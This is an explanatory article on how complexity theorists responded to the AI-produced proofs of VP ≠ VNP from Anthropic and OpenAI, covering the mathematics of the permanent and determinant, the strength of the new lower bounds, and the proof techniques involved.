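# Complexity theorists' reactions to the AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP

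## The conjecture, the two proofs and the theorists who responded

VP ≠ VNP is a theorem of computational complexity theory, the field that studies how much work a computation needs. The theorem is that some polynomials with a short description have no short computation by additions and multiplications. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured it in 1979 as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It remained unproved until 23 November 2026, when the AI company Anthropic and, a few hours later, its competitor OpenAI released proofs written by their AI models. Both companies also released versions that a computer had checked step by step. Over the next ten days a handful of complexity theorists published their views, and those who wrote the most disagreed sharply about what would come next.

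P versus NP, the larger question in the background, is whether a computer can always find a solution to a problem quickly if it can check one quickly. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist at Illinois Tech, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A computer can easily check a proposed group by looking up each of its 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a method for finding such a group that is much faster than trying every set of 300 users, and there are far too many sets to try.

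"Quickly" here means in polynomial time, so the number of steps must stay below some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n⁵. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Fortnow adds that tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to the search for friends, meaning that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. Such problems are called "complete" for NP, and the same idea is important in Valiant's algebraic version.

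### Two sums that differ only in their signs

Valiant replaced yes-or-no problems with polynomials. The two that matter most are the permanent and the determinant, both defined on a square matrix, a table of numbers with as many rows as columns. The permanent is the sum of all the products that can be formed by multiplying one entry from each row, with no two entries from the same column. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products are subtracted, namely those whose entries take an odd number of column swaps to move onto the diagonal.

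In a 2×2 matrix with rows a b and c d, there are two ways to pick one entry from each row and column: a with d, and b with c. The determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For the rows 1 2 and 3 4, the determinant is 1·4 − 2·3 = −2 and the permanent is 1·4 + 2·3 = 10. A 3×3 matrix has six such products. In *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, Gil (2026) calculates that the 3×3 matrix holding the numbers 1 to 9 in order has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

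For an n×n matrix, each sum has n! (n factorial, or n × (n − 1) × … × 1) products, so computing either from its definition quickly becomes impractical as n grows. Both have shortcuts, but one saves far more work than the other. The rough counts below follow Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026), an online explainer. They leave out constant factors and allow only additions and multiplications.

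| Matrix | Determinant by its shortcut (about n⁴ operations) | Permanent by its shortcut (about n²·2ⁿ operations) | Either one from its definition (n! products) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 3.6 million |
| 20×20 | 160,000 | 420 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 30×30 | 810,000 | 970 billion | 2.7 × 10³² |

The determinant has a good shortcut because of its minus signs. If two rows of a matrix are equal, the products cancel in pairs and the determinant is zero, so adding a multiple of one row to another doesn't change the determinant. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, uses such additions to make every entry below the diagonal zero, which leaves only the product along the diagonal. In the example, subtracting three times the first row from the second gives the rows 1 2 and 0 −2, so the determinant is 1·(−2) = −2, as before.

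The permanent of this new matrix is also −2, though the permanent of the original was 10. The step that makes the determinant easy to compute changes the permanent, and in the years since 1979 nobody found a replacement for it.

### Circuits, VP and VNP

Asking whether a replacement exists requires a definition of computation. An algebraic circuit builds a polynomial from variables and constants by addition and multiplication, and it can reuse intermediate results any number of times. Its size is the number of operations. Reuse can make a circuit much smaller. For example, computing x⁸ takes seven multiplications if each step multiplies by x, but three if each step squares the previous result.

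Gaussian elimination does not quite fit this definition because it uses division. Fortnow addresses this in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a Computational Complexity post he wrote the day after the proofs came out. He notes that Berkowitz's algorithm computes the determinant using only additions and multiplications, and still in polynomial size.

Every polynomial has some circuit, so the question of size makes sense only for a family of polynomials, one for each n. VP, named for Valiant, is the set of families whose number of variables, degree and smallest circuit size all grow no faster than a fixed power of n. The degree is limited because repeated squaring reaches x to the power 2ⁿ in n steps, and polynomials of such high degree are unrelated to the determinant or the permanent. Berkowitz's algorithm puts the determinant in VP.

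VNP is the larger class. A family belongs to it if one can write its members as

f(x) = Σ g(x, e), with the sum over all settings of e₁, …, eₘ to 0 or 1,

where g comes from a family in VP and the number m of extra variables is at most polynomial in n. The polynomial g is easy to compute, but the sum has 2ᵐ terms.

The permanent fits this pattern, as the 2×2 case shows. Each entry a, b, c, d has a switch, e₁ to e₄, which is either 0 or 1. The formula is (e₁a + e₂b)(e₃c + e₄d) times a factor such as (1 − e₁e₂) for every two switches that share a row or column. The first two factors give zero if either row has all its switches off, and the other factors give zero if two switches in the same row or column are both on. Of the 16 settings, 14 contribute nothing, and the remaining two contribute ad and bc, whose sum is the permanent. The same construction works for every n×n matrix, with n² switches.

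VNP resembles NP because the settings of the switches correspond to candidate solutions and g corresponds to the quick check of a candidate. But solving an NP problem only requires deciding whether some candidate passes, while a sum over all candidates is closer to counting how many pass. If a matrix has a 1 wherever a worker is qualified for a job and a 0 elsewhere, its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job they are qualified for. Valiant showed that computing permanents of such 0-1 matrices is as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. These counting problems form the class #P. Fortnow also cites Toda's later theorem that a fast method for the permanent would give fast methods for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes built on top of NP.

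On the algebraic side, Valiant proved the matching result that the permanent is complete for VNP. This means that one can write each member of any family in VNP as the permanent of a matrix that is only polynomially larger and has variables and constants as entries. The proof treats the matrix as a network, with the entry in row i and column j as the weight of an arrow from point i to point j. Each product in the permanent then corresponds to a way of covering all the points with closed loops. Valiant designed small pieces of network in which the contributions of inconsistent choices cancel, so that the remaining contributions add up to exactly the required sum. Small circuits for the permanent would thus give small circuits for everything in VNP, so VP equals VNP if and only if the permanent has small circuits.

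The one exception is fields of characteristic 2, where the permanent cannot serve as the hard example. A field is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and it has characteristic 2 if 1 + 1 = 0 in it. This makes −1 and 1 the same number, so the permanent is the same as the determinant, which is easy to compute, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) points out in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Another polynomial has to take the permanent's place. One candidate is the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial, which in the picture of the network counts only the single loops that pass through every point once.

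Valiant originally asked how large a matrix must be for its determinant to equal the permanent of a given matrix. In the 2×2 example, the same size is enough, because replacing b by −b turns the determinant into ad + bc, the permanent of the original matrix. For 3×3 matrices, no choice of signs works. Each of the nine entries occurs in exactly one of the three products with a plus sign and exactly one of the three with a minus sign, so the chosen signs multiply to the same value over either group. To produce the permanent, they would have to multiply to +1 over the first group and −1 over the second. Larger matrices do work, but Fortnow notes that VP ≠ VNP means no matrix of polynomial size, with variables and constants as entries, has the permanent as its determinant.

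Theorists had reasons to expect VP versus VNP to be easier than P versus NP. In Fortnow's account, Valiant himself suggested that algebra might make it easier to tell the permanent and the determinant apart. One reason is that an algebraic circuit has much less freedom than an ordinary computer. It must build the correct polynomial, which then holds for every number one might put in, while a computer that receives only 0s and 1s may manipulate them in any way that works. A proof that no small circuit exists therefore has fewer methods to rule out. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, adds that mathematicians have many more tools when the variables can take, say, any fraction as a value and not just 0 or 1. According to the column, this is why many in the field saw VP versus VNP as a precursor to P versus NP. Aaronson calls it a "warmup" and dates that view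 to the late 1970s.

### Two releases in one evening

Both companies published on GitHub, a code-sharing site, without waiting for a journal. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a report by a Chinese outlet that covers AI, gives the most detailed account of the timing. Anthropic's paper went up at 05:43 Beijing time on 24 November (16:43 on 23 November US Eastern time), and OpenAI's followed 3 hours and 47 minutes later, at 09:30 in Beijing (20:30 Eastern). Other reports agree with the order or the gap, and *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, a Czech news item by miho (2026), also dates both releases to 23 November.

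The order of publication is clear, but it is less clear which proof was found first. According to 新智元, OpenAI wrote in its change log that it had obtained the result on 6 November, offered no evidence for the date, and left the question of priority to mathematicians. Neither company disclosed how long its model had worked on the problem.

Anthropic's paper, *VP ≠ VNP over every field*, is 70 pages long. Its byline is "Claude · Anthropic", Claude being the company's family of AI models, and lists no human. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that, according to Anthropic's repository, an internal research version of Claude discovered the result, wrote the paper and produced the formal proof, and Anthropic's researchers helped to improve the presentation. Kowal (2026), in *Claude zmierzył się z matematycznym problemem sprzed 47 lat*,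 reports the same title and the same credit. The formal proof consists of about 73,000 lines in 324 files of Lean, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof written in its own language.

OpenAI's paper is less than half as long, at 30 pages, but its Lean code is six times as long, at 440,000 lines. OpenAI is the only listed author. The company attributed the work to an unnamed internal model and did not say whether the model belongs to its GPT series. The longer Lean code need not mean a harder proof, because the length of formal code depends on how tersely it is written and how much background has to be formalized first.

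Both papers conclude that circuits for the permanent must grow superpolynomially, or faster than every fixed power of n, and Anthropic's bound is slightly stronger. The words "over every field" in the title of Anthropic's paper refer to the exception described above. Faisal reports that the paper proves the bound for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial over every field, including those of characteristic 2, where the permanent is of no use. Anthropic said explicitly that the result does not settle P versus NP and that no human mathematician had checked the proof when it came out.

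No human name appears on the title page of Anthropic's paper, but the paper cites human work extensively. 新智元 counts more than a hundred references, from a 1918 article by Hardy and Ramanujan, through work by Valiant, Strassen and Mulmuley, to a recent manuscript credited to OpenAI.

The week before the VP ≠ VNP proofs came out, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 24 November, the day after the VP ≠ VNP releases, OpenAI released nine more papers, as miho reports. One determines exactly how fast the work of multiplying two matrices must grow with their size, and another does much the same for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. Anything a theorist wrote after that evening is partly a response to those results too.

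### The theorists and what they published

Three people wrote at length under their own names. Two of them, Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, share the blog *Computational Complexity*. Fortnow teaches the theory of computation, as he describes in the blog post *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), and wrote *The Golden Ticket*, a popular book about P versus NP. Gasarch is at the University of Maryland. He mentions in the blog post *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that he wrote his doctoral thesis on oracles, imaginary black boxes that answer some hard question in a single step. Theorists use oracles to show that whole families of proof techniques cannot settle P versus NP. Neither man declares a tie to an AI company in his posts about the November results.

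Aaronson, who writes the blog *Shtetl-Optimized* and has published a long survey of P versus NP, has a past connection to OpenAI, one of the two companies whose work he was assessing, and has criticized it publicly. In an earlier post he counted himself among the "former OpenAI employees" who had signed an open letter asking the company to be more transparent about its restructuring.

Three more researchers, all at British universities, commented briefly to *New Scientist*: Tom Gur of Cambridge, Varun Kanade of Oxford and Ben Livshits of Imperial College London. This report takes their remarks from a Chinese newspaper's summary, so it does not have their exact wording.

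This is a small group, and it wrote fast. Aaronson prefaced his comparison of the two proofs with the words "From what little I understand so far". The responses are the first impressions of people who know the problem very well and had had the papers for somewhere between a few hours and ten days. In order, they are:

- 24 November, around midday: Fortnow explains the result in his post *VP ≠ VNP*. He discusses only Anthropic's proof, although OpenAI's had been public since the evening before. He ranks it as the year's most important result in complexity so far and considers P versus NP still far out of reach.
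- 24 November, late afternoon: Aaronson responds to both proofs, sets their bounds side by side and offers a first guess at how the arguments work. He adds a link to Fortnow's post for readers who want more.
- 25 November: Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he now feels, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. What set off the post was OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform, which he and his guests had come across over dinner the night before while still trying to digest VP ≠ VNP.
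- 26 November: 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, relays the *New Scientist* report. Gur considers the advance far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before, Kanade expects P versus NP to need new mathematics, and Livshits comments on AI's arrival at research level.
- 29 November: Gasarch publishes Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). As the title suggests, it is mostly about the other result. He records in passing that both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, and admits that the possibility of a proved lower bound for matrix multiplication had never occurred to him.
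- 3 December: Fortnow returns to the subject in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, addressed to the new readers whom the Riemann hypothesis had brought to P versus NP. He does not expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, from a human or a machine.
- 3 December: Quanta Magazine covers both proofs in Konstantin Kakaes's column. Kakaes quotes Fortnow's ranking of the result and judges it to be of interest mostly to complexity theorists for now.

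## How large a result theorists judged it to be

Fortnow ranked the theorem first for the year, while Kakaes thought it would interest mostly complexity theorists. The two judgments are compatible because Fortnow was comparing VP ≠ VNP with other theorems in his field and Kakaes was considering its effect outside that field.

Fortnow called the theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" on Computational Complexity, and added that this was saying a lot for 2026. Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts with solutions to 372 open problems. The next day, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that if those proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. He singled out a faster method for multiplying matrices, a proof of the unique games conjecture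 (which concerns how closely fast methods can approximate the best solution to an optimization problem) and a proof that programs with very little memory gain nothing essential from random choices. Aaronson mentions that by late November the two companies had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slowly any method must solve certain NP problems.

Fortnow put VP ≠ VNP above all of these because, he said, theorists had long considered it a major step toward proving lower bounds, which state that every computation of some kind needs at least a certain amount of work. He had written that none of the October results brought P versus NP any closer. The words "for now" were prudent, since OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication came out the same week. In a 29 November post on Computational Complexity, Gasarch listed both theorems as cases where "the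 universe had other ideas" than he did.

Aaronson also judges the theorem by its distance from P ≠ NP when he calls it a "warmup". But he calls the conjecture "central" too, and a problem that nobody solved in 47 years is hard in its own right. Kakaes goes a little further in Quanta Magazine and reports that many experts saw it as a prerequisite for proving P ≠ NP. His reservation is about practical use. He considers P versus NP the only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems with immediate practical consequences, partly because online encryption relies on problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. It is still unknown whether VP ≠ VNP has any bearing on P versus NP. The theorem also doesn't change how people compute permanents, because they had no fast method before it.

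Tom Gur judged that the advance goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had. That judgment can be compared against more than fifty years of attempts to prove lower bounds for algebraic circuits. According to 张, Gur also sees the result as a powerful tool for studying why some problems are hard, though he thinks its range of application needs more study, which will take time.

### What theorists could prove before November

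Theorists could prove very little about unrestricted circuits. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026), a paper from the same month as the AI proofs, still gives t log t operations, up to a constant factor, as the strongest known lower bound for an explicit polynomial of moderate degree in t variables. That bound dated from 1983 and was a logarithmic factor better than the obvious one, since any circuit needs at least t − 1 operations to combine t variables.

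It rests on two ideas. The first, which Volker Strassen published in 1973, is to count solutions. If the t powers x₁ᵗ, …, xₜᵗ all equal 1, each variable has t possible complex values, so there are tᵗ solutions. A circuit for these powers corresponds to a system of equations, one for each operation. Each addition gives a linear equation, and each multiplication gives a quadratic one, which can at most double the number of solutions. A circuit that computes all t powers therefore needs at least log₂(tᵗ) = t log₂ t multiplications.

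This bound is for computing t polynomials at once. Walter Baur and Strassen extended it to a single polynomial in 1983 by showing that any circuit for a polynomial can be converted into one that computes all its partial derivatives and is only a constant factor larger. The partial derivatives of x₁ᵗ⁺¹ + … + xₜᵗ⁺¹ are Strassen's t powers, each multiplied by a constant, so this sum is about as hard to compute as the powers.

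The method can't prove a much larger lower bound. A system of t equations of degree d in t variables has at most dᵗ isolated solutions, so counting them can't show that more than t log₂ d multiplications are needed. If d is at most a fixed power of t, this is again at most a constant times t log t.

An n×n matrix has n² entries, and 新智元 reports that in over forty years nobody proved that computing its permanent takes more than order n² log n operations. For a 1000×1000 matrix, n² log₂ n is about 10 million operations, while the best known method needs about 10³⁰⁷.

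Theorists had done much better for circuits that are restricted in some way. The most celebrated case is constant depth. The depth of a circuit is the number of layers of operations between input and output, and in these circuits a single operation may add or multiply any number of terms. Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Sébastien Tavenas studied iterated matrix multiplication, which asks for one entry of the product of d matrices of size n×n. As *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) states their theorem, a circuit with at most Δ layers of multiplication needs size at least

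n^(d^ε), with ε = exp(−O(Δ)).

If d grows slowly with n, this is superpolynomial for every fixed Δ, but it weakens very quickly as layers are added. If the constant hidden in the O is 1 and d is 20, the exponent on n is about 3.0 for one layer of multiplication, 1.5 for two and 1.2 for three. General circuits can have far more than three layers.

One can also write iterated matrix multiplication as the permanent of a moderately larger matrix, so the permanent has no small circuits of constant depth either. But iterated matrix multiplication is in VP, because multiplying the matrices one after another takes about dn³ operations. The theorem thus shows that shallow circuits for this polynomial must be large, even though it has small circuits when depth is unrestricted. Michael Forbes later extended the theorem to every field, including those of characteristic 2, where even the permanent has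 small circuits.

Specialists knew about this weakness. *Depth Hierarchies for Symmetric Algebraic Circuits* (2026) concedes that such results arguably reveal "more about the weakness of the restricted models" than about the permanent. Its example is Ran Raz's 2004 lower bound for multilinear formulas, in which no variable may be multiplied by itself and no intermediate result may be reused. Raz's bound holds for both the permanent and the determinant, and an argument that doesn't distinguish between them can't prove Valiant's conjecture.

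One notable exception was symmetric circuits, which keep their structure when the rows and columns of the matrix are reordered. Theorists had already separated the permanent from the determinant for these circuits. But the smallest circuit for a symmetric polynomial need not be symmetric. Gaussian elimination, for instance, is not symmetric because it starts with one particular row.

Gur's verdict seems fair given this record. The new proofs apply to all algebraic circuits and establish something that is false for the determinant.

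### How far the new bounds go

Anthropic's paper shows that circuits for the n×n permanent need size 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))). OpenAI's bound has the same form, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The Ω hides a positive constant factor.

These expressions are easier to read as powers of n. Since n = 2^(log n), Anthropic's bound is n^((log n)^(1/3)) and OpenAI's is n^((log n)^(1/4)), with the hidden constant set to 1. Both exponents grow extremely slowly but without limit, so each bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. Anthropic's exceeds nᵏ once log n is greater than k³, and OpenAI's once log n is greater than k⁴.

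| Power of n | Anthropic's bound passes it when | OpenAI's bound passes it when |
|---|---|---|
| n² | log₂ n > 8 (n > 256) | log₂ n > 16 (n > 65,536) |
| n³ | log₂ n > 27 (n > 134 million) | log₂ n > 81 (n > 2.4 × 10²⁴) |
| n⁴ | log₂ n > 64 (n > 1.8 × 10¹⁹) | log₂ n > 256 (n > 1.2 × 10⁷⁷) |

The numbers only illustrate the growth, because the true constants may be quite different. If the constant in Anthropic's bound were 1/10 instead of 1, the bound would exceed n² only when log₂ n exceeded 8,000, that is, for a matrix whose number of rows has more than 2,400 digits.

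For small matrices, the new bounds are worse than the old one. With all constants again set to 1, the 1983 bound of n² log₂ n is larger than Anthropic's until n reaches about 4,450 and larger than OpenAI's until n reaches about 10 million, so it gives a higher guaranteed minimum for a 1000×1000 permanent. But Valiant's conjecture is about how the number of operations grows with n, and a bound of n² log n, whatever its constant, doesn't rule out computing the permanent in n³ operations.

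The lower bound is still very far below the best known upper bound, which Aaronson gives as roughly 2ⁿ. He remarks that such gaps are common. The upper bound comes from Ryser's formula, which replaces the n! products in the permanent with a sum over the 2ⁿ sets of columns. For each set, the formula adds the entries in those columns within each row, multiplies the row sums, and adds or subtracts the product depending on the size of the set. For the 2×2 matrix with rows a b and c d, this gives (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd, which is ad + bc.

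For a matrix with a million rows, Anthropic's bound is about 2⁵⁴ operations if the constant is 1, while Ryser's formula needs about 2 to the power of a million. The true number could be almost anywhere in between. For example, a circuit of size n^(log n) would be consistent with both theorems because it is superpolynomial, yet it would need only about 2³⁹⁷ operations for a million rows. So although Valiant's question has been answered, how hard the permanent is remains mostly unknown.

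Anthropic's theorem has the larger exponent but isn't stronger in every respect. 新智元 reports that OpenAI's bound also covers border circuits, which need only come arbitrarily close to a polynomial. For example, ((x + εy)³ − x³)/(3ε) equals x²y + εxy² + ε²y³/3, so it approaches x²y as ε shrinks, although no single value of ε gives x²y exactly. A lower bound for border circuits also rules out small circuits that rely on such approximations, but OpenAI's Lean code checks only the bound for exact circuits.

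### What "over every field" means

The title of Anthropic's paper refers to every field, while Aaronson writes that the lower bounds are said to hold over all fields except those of characteristic 2. Both can be right, because the title is about VP and VNP, whereas Aaronson is writing about the permanent.

A circuit takes its constants from some field, so VP and VNP have a separate version for each field, such as the rational numbers, the complex numbers, or the integers modulo a prime. Valiant's conjecture is therefore a collection of statements, and a proof for one field need not work for another. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* notes that the old t log t record was the best known over any field, so no field had been easier to start with.

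In characteristic 2 the permanent can't be hard, because it equals the determinant. In the earlier example with rows 1 2 and 3 4, the determinant was −2 and the permanent was 10, and both leave remainder 0 when divided by 2.

The Hamiltonian cycle polynomial avoids this problem because it includes only some of the permanent's products. For a 3×3 matrix with rows a b c, d e f and g h i, the permanent has six products, but only bfg and cdh describe a single loop through all three points, so the polynomial is bfg + cdh. For n points, it has (n − 1)! of the n! products, so it doesn't equal the determinant even where plus and minus signs are equivalent. Valiant proved that it is complete for VNP over every field. A superpolynomial lower bound for it therefore separates the two classes over all fields, including those of characteristic 2, where the permanent is easy to compute.

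### A consequence the theorists did not mention

VP ≠ VNP also has a consequence for whether algorithms need randomness, regardless of any progress toward P versus NP. Neither Fortnow nor Aaronson draws this consequence in his post on the theorem.

Polynomial identity testing is the problem of deciding whether the polynomial a given circuit computes is zero, meaning that all its terms cancel, as they do in (x + y)² − x² − 2xy − y². Multiplying everything out can take exponential time, but substituting random numbers is a much faster test. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, if a nonzero polynomial has degree d and each variable takes a random value from a set of N numbers, the result is zero with probability at most d/N. For degree 100 and the numbers from 1 to 10,000, one trial goes wrong at most 1% of the time, and a few repetitions make an error very unlikely. Without randomness, the best known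 algorithms for general circuits take exponential time, according to *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*.

Valentine Kabanets and Russell Impagliazzo connected this problem to lower bounds in the early 2000s. They showed that a fast test without randomness would imply new lower bounds, and that lower bounds would give a better test. The second result, the relevant one here, uses a polynomial that needs large circuits, such as the permanent. The test evaluates this hard polynomial on many overlapping parts of a short list of numbers, called the seed, and feeds the values into the circuit being tested. If a small circuit for a nonzero polynomial gave zero for every seed, one could convert it into a small circuit for the hard polynomial, which the lower bound rules out. Trying every seed from a suitable finite range therefore determines with certainty whether the circuit computes the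 zero polynomial.

A stronger lower bound allows a shorter seed. With Anthropic's bound and a constant of 1, guaranteeing that the permanent needs s operations takes a matrix size n with log₂ n = (log₂ s)^(3/4). For s = 65,536, this gives n = 256. That matrix has as many entries as the circuit has operations, so the seed saves nothing at this scale. As s grows, n falls below every fixed power of s, such as the tenth or the hundredth root. For polynomials of moderate degree over the rational numbers, this gives an identity test without randomness that runs in subexponential time, taking less than 2^(s^δ) steps for every δ > 0 once s is large enough. An exponential lower bound for the permanent would reduce the time much further, to 2 raised to a fixed power of log s.

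## What theorists found new in the proofs

Most of the ingredients that theorists recognized in the proofs are decades old. Fortnow writes on the blog Computational Complexity that Anthropic's proof uses a variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a theory from the 1980s, to split the problem into two cases, then settles one with a rank argument and the other with diagonalization. Aaronson, commenting on both papers, describes a "highly nontrivial" compression or shortening that ends in a diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". On these accounts, the main novelties are the combination of ingredients and the compression step.

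Accounts differ on how much the two proofs have in common. Aaronson thinks the techniques look similar, 张 reports that they share some ideas but differ at key steps, and 新智元 writes that the companies used different approaches. Fortnow's remarks on the asymptotic spectrum and the two cases concern Anthropic's paper and may not apply to OpenAI's. The two bounds have different exponents, 4/3 and 5/4, so the arguments must differ at least in quantitative details.

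### A theory built for matrix multiplication

Strassen developed the asymptotic spectrum between 1986 and 1991 to study how few arithmetic operations are needed to multiply matrices. He represented these computations with tensors, which are tables of numbers like matrices but with three or more dimensions.

A small example is multiplying a₀ + a₁x by b₀ + b₁x and dropping the x² term, which gives a₀b₀ + (a₀b₁ + a₁b₀)x. Computing this exactly takes three multiplications, but two are enough to approximate it. The two products are a₀b₀ and (a₀ + εa₁)(b₀ + εb₁). Subtracting the first from the second and dividing by ε gives a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + εa₁b₁, and the unwanted last term approaches zero as ε does.

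Such approximations reduce the number of multiplications in an exact computation when the computation is nested in itself, so that the coefficients a₀, a₁, b₀ and b₁ are themselves polynomials of the same kind in a new variable. Two levels then need only 7 multiplications, instead of the 3 × 3 = 9 needed when each level is done separately. As the number of levels grows, the average factor per level approaches 2. Strassen's theory is about this limit.

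The asymptotic spectrum is a set of functions called spectral points. As Vrana and Zuiddam (2026), in *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected*, define it, a spectral point gives every tensor a nonnegative number and obeys four rules:

- A single multiplication has the value 1.
- The values of two computations add up if one places them side by side.
- The values multiply if one nests one computation in the other.
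- If linear substitutions turn one tensor into another, the value doesn't increase.

For matrices, the only function that satisfies these rules is the rank, which is the number of independent rows. Tensors have many spectral points, and nobody knows how to construct all of them. The simplest are the flattening ranks, which count how many independent combinations of one input a computation uses. In the example this number is 2, because both a₀ and a₁ matter. No spectral point exceeds the long-run cost, so that cost is at least 2 per level, and the approximation shows that it is at most 2. The smallest value a spectral point gives this tensor is about 1.89. Vrana and Zuiddam prove that the values for any tensor of complex numbers form an interval without gaps, so here every number from about 1.89 to 2 occurs.

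Strassen also proved a duality theorem. One can obtain many nested copies of a tensor s from roughly the same number of copies of a tensor t if and only if every spectral point gives s at most the value it gives t. So whenever this conversion is impossible, some spectral point proves it.

The same theory describes how many operations matrix multiplication takes. If multiplying two n×n matrices takes about n^ω operations, the spectral points of 2×2 matrix multiplication have values from 4 to 2^ω. Strassen's own 1969 method multiplies 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, so 2^ω is at most 7 and ω is at most about 2.81. Wigderson and Zuiddam's (2025) survey of the theory covers both old and new applications. Vrana and Zuiddam's paper, dated three weeks before the AI proofs, lists uses as distant as the capacity of noisy communication channels and statistical hypothesis testing,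 but not a lower bound for the permanent.

### Rank arguments and diagonalization

A rank argument turns each polynomial into a matrix so that polynomials that are easy to build give matrices of low rank. For example, the coefficients of x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ can be written in a table with a row for each x and a column for each y. The rows are 1 0 and 0 1, so the rank is 2. The product (x₁ + 2x₂)(3y₁ + y₂) gives the rows 3 1 and 6 2, and the second is twice the first, so the rank is 1. Any product of this form has rank at most 1, so no single one equals x₁y₁ + x₂y₂. The rank of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their ranks, so a sum with n pairs of variables needs n products. Raz's bound for multilinear formulas and the bound for constant-depth circuits also use the ranks of such tables.

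Diagonalization constructs an object that differs from everything on a list. For a list of circuits C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, the function g(i) = Cᵢ(i) + 1 differs from each circuit Cᵢ on input i, so no circuit on the list computes g. If C₁ gives 4 on input 1, C₂ gives 0 on input 2 and C₃ gives 7 on input 3, then g gives 5, 1 and 8 on those inputs. Georg Cantor used this idea in 1891 to show that the real numbers are uncountable, and Fortnow surveyed its uses in complexity theory in 2000.

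It is easy to construct a polynomial that small circuits can't compute, but hard to keep it inside VNP, as a proof of Valiant's conjecture requires. Finding g(i) from its definition requires evaluating Cᵢ, so g tends to be harder to compute than anything on the list. If g does stay inside VNP, Valiant's completeness theorem transfers its hardness to the permanent.

An older theorem shows how splitting a proof into two cases can help. In 1982 Ravi Kannan proved that for every power nᵏ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains a problem that no Boolean circuits of size nᵏ can solve. If some NP problem has no circuits of polynomial size, that problem is an example, because NP lies inside the second level. If all NP problems have such circuits, the whole hierarchy collapses to its second level. Diagonalization gives a problem higher in the hierarchy that circuits of size nᵏ cannot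 solve, and the collapse puts that problem in the second level. The theorem holds in both cases, although nobody knows which one is true.

Kannan's argument yields a different problem for each power of n, while Valiant's conjecture requires a single polynomial, the permanent, to need more operations than every fixed power of n. Suppose diagonalization produces a polynomial in VNP that needs more than n¹⁰ operations, and small circuits for the permanent would give this polynomial a circuit with n³⁰ operations. To reach a contradiction, a proof must shorten that circuit to below n¹⁰ operations. This may be the purpose of the compression in the new proofs, and it would explain why Aaronson calls that step highly nontrivial.

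The duality theorem suggests how Anthropic's proof might combine a rank argument with diagonalization. If some measure resembling a spectral point is too large for the permanent to have small circuits, that measure gives the lower bound directly. A rank argument would suit this case, since the simplest spectral points are ranks. If no such measure exists, duality would provide a conversion that makes certain computations very short, and diagonalization would then show that this is impossible. This is a guess, because the brief summaries by Fortnow and Aaronson don't explain how the variant of the spectrum produces the two cases.

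Human theorists had already connected diagonalization with Valiant's conjecture. In *Iterated Lower Bound Formulas*, Santhanam and Tzameret (2024) studied the ideal proof system (IPS), in which an algebraic circuit serves as a proof that a set of equations has no solution. They used diagonalization to construct a sequence of logical formulas that have no polynomial-size IPS proofs if and only if VP ≠ VNP. The AI proofs therefore also give a lower bound on the size of IPS proofs.

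### Why diagonalization matters: the barriers

Theorists care whether a proof uses diagonalization because of barriers, theorems that rule out whole families of proof techniques for P versus NP. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found the natural proofs barrier in the 1990s. It applies to lower bounds that rest on a property of functions with these features:

- No function with small circuits has the property.
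- A sizable share of all functions have it.
- One can check for it quickly, given the complete table of a function's values.

Such a property would contradict most cryptographers' belief that small circuits can compute pseudorandom functions. No fast test can distinguish the table of values of a pseudorandom function from a random table. But the property would supply such a test, because many random tables have it and no pseudorandom table does. If the cryptographers are right, nobody can find a natural proof against circuits powerful enough to compute pseudorandom functions.

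Rank arguments are usually natural in this sense, because a computer can calculate ranks quickly and most matrices have high rank. For example, more than 99% of 10×10 matrices of 0s and 1s have rank at least 8 modulo 2. Diagonalization constructs one particular function that disagrees with every small circuit, and the argument implies nothing about a random function. Aaronson therefore thinks diagonalization should allow the new proofs to avoid the barrier. Fortnow's description includes a rank argument but still fits this view, because the rank argument covers only one of the two cases and the proof as a whole need not be natural.

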